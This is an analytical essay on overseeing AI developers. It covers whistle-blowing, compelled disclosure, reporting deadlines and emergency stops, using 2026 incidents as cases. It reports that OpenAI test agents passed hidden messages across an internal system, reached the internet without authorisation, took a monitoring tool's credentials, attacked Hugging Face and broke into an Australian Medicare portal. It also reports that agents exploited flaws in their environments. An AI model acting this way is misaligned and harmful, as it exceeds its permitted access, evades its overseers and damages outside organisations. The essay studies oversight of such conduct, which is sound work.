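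### Employees who speak up

Whistle-blowers can tell an overseer where to look, and a right of access alone does not provide that information. For example, an engineer who thinks a test was rigged can identify the relevant file among millions.

OpenAI once made it difficult for former employees to criticize the company. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said in 2024 that he had signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI, or to disclose the agreement itself, only to avoid losing shares he had already earned. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his shares so that the agreement would not bind him. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the term should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then backed away from the agreements. Even if it never enforced them, the threat of losing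 shares could have silenced former employees, who were among the people best informed about OpenAI's safety practices.

California's protection for employees who report serious dangers therefore fills a gap, though it covers only those whose work concerns critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the same evidence would have to rely on other laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping objectors' names with the supervisor so that a junior employee could object without being punished. They compare this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line may pull to stop production.

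The terms of an evaluator's access can affect how much it learns from employees. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team, while Apollo's assessors at OpenAI may speak only to authorised employees. Managers may be least likely to authorise an employee who has doubts about a project. Anyone at the company should therefore be able to contact evaluators in confidence, even if the evaluators need the company's permission to publish what they hear.

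Whistle-blowing can't replace routine access, because people report only what they have noticed and are willing to risk their careers over. No employee seems to have known about Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, OpenAI's engineers had seen some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

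### Powers to compel documents

When a company refuses to cooperate, overseers need someone who can force it to. Ellen Aprill, who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish little.

Lawsuits like Musk's can force companies to disclose such information, but only on subjects the plaintiff chooses. A regulator with the power to demand raw transcripts and question staff under oath could learn more, provided it employed people who could interpret the answers. Its legal right to ask would also let it set the scope of an inquiry, so OpenAI could not exclude its safeguards as it could with METR. Nor would the regulator have to worry, as METR did, about future invitations.

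Under legal compulsion, employees who talked freely to METR might say much less with a lawyer beside them, and a company that expects demands for its internal criticism may stop writing it down. Voluntary access would therefore make sense for routine work, with compulsion used when a company withholds something or a serious incident occurs. The law would also have to require developers to keep test transcripts and safety logs for a fixed period, because an order to produce a record is useless if the company never made it or has already deleted it.

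## Whether knowledge arrives in time to stop anything

An overseer with full access can still learn of a danger too late. OpenAI's staff, who had at least as much access as any outsider, noticed the first signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The delay between a dangerous event and a stop has four parts:

1. From the event to its detection. Something has gone wrong and nobody has noticed.
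2. From detection to understanding. Somebody has noticed, but nobody has worked out how serious it is.
3. From understanding to the overseer. The company knows, but the people who could intervene don't.
4. From the overseer to a stop. The overseer knows, but still has to decide what to do and get the company to obey.

Most reforms speed up only one step in the response to a problem. Better monitoring speeds up detection, a legal deadline for reports gets news to the overseer sooner, and an emergency power shortens the time needed to stop the problem. It therefore helps to know which steps take the most time, and two incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to show this.

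### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On 7 May OpenAI began a training run for an experimental model. Within days its agents were leaving one another messages on an internal system meant for something else. On 26 May agents first reached the internet, which they were not supposed to be able to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team observed both the messages and the internet access about a month before 27 June. OpenAI therefore seems to have detected the internet access within days.

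Understanding it took much longer. On 11 June OpenAI began training another experimental model, which was designed to be highly persistent and could read the messages earlier agents had left. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI deleted the messages, repaired the flaw the agents had used and, according to CyberScoop, resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The agents had a new way to communicate by 8 July, and they attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

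Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents, and it told the public the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but says this is clear only with hindsight. That is a fair defence of the team that saw a few odd messages in May, but a weaker one of the decision to restart after the outage, when the agents had already broken out once. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) relays a New York Times report that employees had warned management months earlier about poor monitoring of the tests, and were told that the tests had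 to keep up with the release schedule. If the report is right, the company's hurry contributed to the delay.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents at other organisations was that nobody was monitoring the tests. That is only partly true of OpenAI. Its monitoring was poor but did produce a warning, which its recipients misjudged.

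### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent retrieved internal files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

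Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion at the time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of earlier tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

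OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion (83 in Australian time, since it was already 19 June there). It emailed an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

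| Part of the delay | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event to detection | A few days, from 26 May | Up to 55 days, from 18 June to 12 August |
| Detection to understanding | Almost eight weeks, to 20 July | None documented |
| Understanding to the overseer | About a day | 29 days, then nine more within the Australian government |
| Overseer to a stop | Hugging Face had already contained the attack | Only the flaw in the website was left to fix |

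Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours, counting from 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He also said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". But a deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew, and an earlier email to the same inbox could still have gone unread by the right person for days.

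OpenAI published news of the Hugging Face attack within a day of understanding what had happened, so the same rule would have made no difference if the 72 hours had started at that point.

Detection may also get slower. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. OpenAI has already missed some intrusions by its own agents. Görgen notes that the research group Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

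### Seven overseers on one timeline

Suppose every kind of overseer had been in place at OpenAI that summer, including those that existing laws provide for only from 2027 or 2028. How soon the reports arrived would depend on whether their deadlines ran from the alert of 27 June or from 20 July, when OpenAI recognised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The table assumes that quarterly summaries follow calendar quarters and that the auditor examines 2026 early in 2027.

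| Overseer | Learns of it, if the June alert counts | Learns of it, if only recognition in July counts | What it could still have prevented at best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded supervisor | Late May to 27 June | The same, since it need not wait for a report | The restart of 7 July and the attack |
| Board committee | Within days, if managers pass the alert on | 20 or 21 July | The same, if it heard before 7 July and its powers cover tests |
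| 72-hour report | 30 June | 23 July | The attack, if the official could order a stop |
| 15-day report | 12 July | 4 August | Perhaps the last day of the attack |
| Quarterly summary | 30 June | 30 September | The attack, if the summary mentioned the alert and the official could order a stop |
| Annual audit | Early 2027 | Early 2027 | A similar incident later |
| Lawsuit | After 16 July | After 16 July | A similar incident later |

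The 72-hour and 15-day clocks start only after the company has recognised an incident. They differ by 12 days, while OpenAI took almost eight weeks to understand what its staff had seen. Starting the clock earlier, for example at New York's "reasonable belief", therefore helps more than shortening the deadline.

Even so, the alert of 27 June would probably not have triggered a report in New York or California. Nobody had been hurt, and the staff on call didn't think anything serious had happened. A broader definition that included any escape from a test environment would have covered it, but would also have led to many more reports. The official who received the report would also have needed the power to halt a test, which none of the American state laws provides.

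The quarterly summary and the audit are done on a schedule, so the company can't postpone them by being slow to recognise an incident. But the people writing a summary for 30 June would have relied on colleagues who had dismissed the alert three days earlier, and might well have left the alert out. An auditor could have looked through old alerts and found that staff had wrongly dismissed this one. That would have helped correct the procedure, but it would have come too late to stop the attack.

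An outsider can sue only after learning that something has happened. Here the first public sign was Hugging Face's disclosure. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, about six weeks after the attack. A court can act within days in an emergency, but only if someone who knows of the danger asks it to.

An embedded supervisor does best in the table because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting to it. But the table overstates how well it would have done, since OpenAI's own employees had the same information and drew the wrong conclusion, and a supervisor might have agreed with them on 27 June. Its main advantage over them would have been that it wasn't responsible for the release schedule.

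The best opportunity to intervene came between 4 and 7 July. The outage had made the problem obvious, and the evaluations had already stopped, so keeping them stopped for another week or two would have caused little further disruption. A supervisor could have refused to allow a restart until OpenAI explained how the agents had got out and why they could not do so again, even without understanding everything the agents had done. OpenAI could hardly have given a convincing answer, since the agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the restart.

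A board committee could have asked the same question if a standing rule had required managers to tell it about any outage that agents caused. But 4 July was a Saturday and a public holiday, and evaluations resumed on the Tuesday. The committee's part-time directors would have had to meet over the holiday weekend, or have a rule that nothing restarts until they have met.

### How much warning each kind of decision gives

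A public release gives an overseer the most warning. Staff have to test the model, prepare safeguards and plan a launch, so a committee has weeks to read the results and object. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage.

A large training run also takes planning, so an overseer can hear about it well before it begins. But nobody can know at that point how the model will turn out. According to Axios, OpenAI found that during one run its agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings when they lacked the tools they needed, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Permission at the start would not have prevented this. An overseer would need to review the run again at agreed points while it was under way, and have the right to pause it.

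Internal use can begin with almost no warning, because employees may start working with a model as soon as it is useful, without a launch date or public announcement. Agents may also connect to outside systems during training or testing, as in the Medicare case. A company that wants its overseers to have a say must therefore add a decision point, for example by requiring approval before a new model gets access to the internet or to other employees' files.

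Agents acting in real time give the least warning. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from their first foothold to wide control of the company's servers in under 13 hours. A committee would struggle to convene that quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the problem to a fast-moving stock market, where exchanges halt trading at a preset level. An AI developer could likewise set tests to shut down automatically if there is any unauthorised internet connection. Agents must be unable to interfere with this mechanism, because in July OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to its own monitoring tool.

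Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that letting a system run faster than people can respond is a decision to give up control. They want two people to approve that decision beforehand, as with any other irreversible decision. This lets overseers act while there is still time, but it requires them to judge in advance how an agent might misbehave.

A veto over releases would not have prevented either incident. OpenAI (2026) describes the more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The model that got into the Medicare portal was also for internal use only, so nobody would have asked the holder of a release veto about either model.

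The other model in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had weakened its refusals of dangerous requests to measure the most it could do, so the decision to release Sol with its normal safeguards was irrelevant to whether this test was safe. Testing can be more dangerous than release, because a good test of a model's hacking ability requires removing the protections that customers would encounter.

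This is a serious gap in any arrangement built around releases. OpenAI's safety committee may be able to close it if its approval right over safety and security extends to internal tests. Anthropic's trustees would have to rely on the directors they elect, who could act in time only if they knew a risky test was planned.

### Time to build and time to check

If checking a model takes longer than building it, an overseer will be late however quickly it hears of each problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance. The review would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what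 remains unexplained. A body independent of the developer would define a complete review.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and a review takes six. When the review of the first model ends, the second has been ready for two months and the third is half built, so the findings come too late to influence the second. With only one review team, the delay grows by two months with every model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the resulting backlog of unresolved questions "review debt."

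They don't treat the two numbers as a measure of safety, because a review can be long and inadequate or short and excellent. They see no reason why checking a model should take less time than training it, and they don't claim that control is lost when the two times are equal. They chose the name "time to check" because a review can end on schedule without anyone having fully understood the model.

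A developer could also easily manipulate the numbers by starting the first clock late or declaring a superficial review complete. Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would keep both clocks, with raw logs and separate times for each stage of development. Until one exists, the developer would keep the clocks itself and publish its definitions alongside the results.

The numbers alone don't stop anything, so each developer would also announce in advance what it must finish before its next major step, such as resolving every serious incident before starting another training run. This rule would probably do more good than the numbers. It would have required OpenAI to finish investigating the outage before the restart of 7 July. But the proposal makes such a rule binding only later, through a contract between developers, because a company that bound itself alone could fall behind its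 rivals. Until then, a developer that broke its own rule would have to explain itself in public but could carry on.

The first clock also has no natural end for a prototype that the developer never plans to release, because it stops only when a model is ready for release. The model in the Medicare case and the main model in the Hugging Face attack were both such prototypes. The definition should also include the point when employees or agents begin to use a model for real work.

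Rosenbacke and colleagues also briefly mention the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment of it. They estimate it at about two months for the Hugging Face incident and warn against generalising from one case. This may be the most useful figure for an overseer, because it measures the delay that caused the damage. If OpenAI published it for every serious alert, outsiders could see whether the company was getting quicker at assessing them.

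### The cost of stopping too early

Most warnings like the one of 27 June are probably harmless, and stopping everything at each one will do a lot of damage. Suppose a developer gets 50 such alerts a year and one of them precedes a real attack. Pausing the affected test for two days each time would lose 100 days of testing to prevent one attack. That loss is reasonable if the test is one of many, but it would be far too great if each alert stopped work throughout the company. Early stops should therefore be short and limited to the affected work.

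Halting tests can also harm safety research, since many of the tests a nervous overseer would stop are meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. Scientific American reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access in the experiment behind its incident, whereas at Anthropic and Meta the connection was a mistake. Someone who saw only the network traffic might not have been able to tell whether the access was deliberate. A call to the people running the test might have settled the question, which is a good reason to ask first whenever there is time.

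Early information is also often wrong. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that in its first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported only limited access and said it was still assessing the effects. A much fuller account followed on 27 July. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected what it had said about third parties, explaining that the maintainers of the hacking test OpenAI was using had not helped run it. Hugging Face was right to publish the first notice when it did, because it said what it didn't know. But an overseer who acted on the uncorrected account might have blamed the wrong organisation.

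The usual answer to this problem is to grant emergency powers that expire unless someone confirms them, but it is hard to choose how long the first stop should last. If a supervisor had halted the evaluation on 27 June, a three-day stop would have ended on 30 June and a two-week stop on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI did not understand what was happening until 20 July, 23 days after the alert, though it might have investigated faster with its tests suspended.

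A confirming body that required proof of danger would therefore have let either stop lapse. It would do better to ask whether the company had explained the warning. On 30 June OpenAI could not have explained why its agents were passing messages across a network meant to keep them apart, and the lack of an explanation would have been enough to extend the stop for that one evaluation. The company could have ended the stop at any time by finding the explanation. Halting a training run or a release costs far more, so a supervisor who wanted to do so should have to show more than an unexplained warning.
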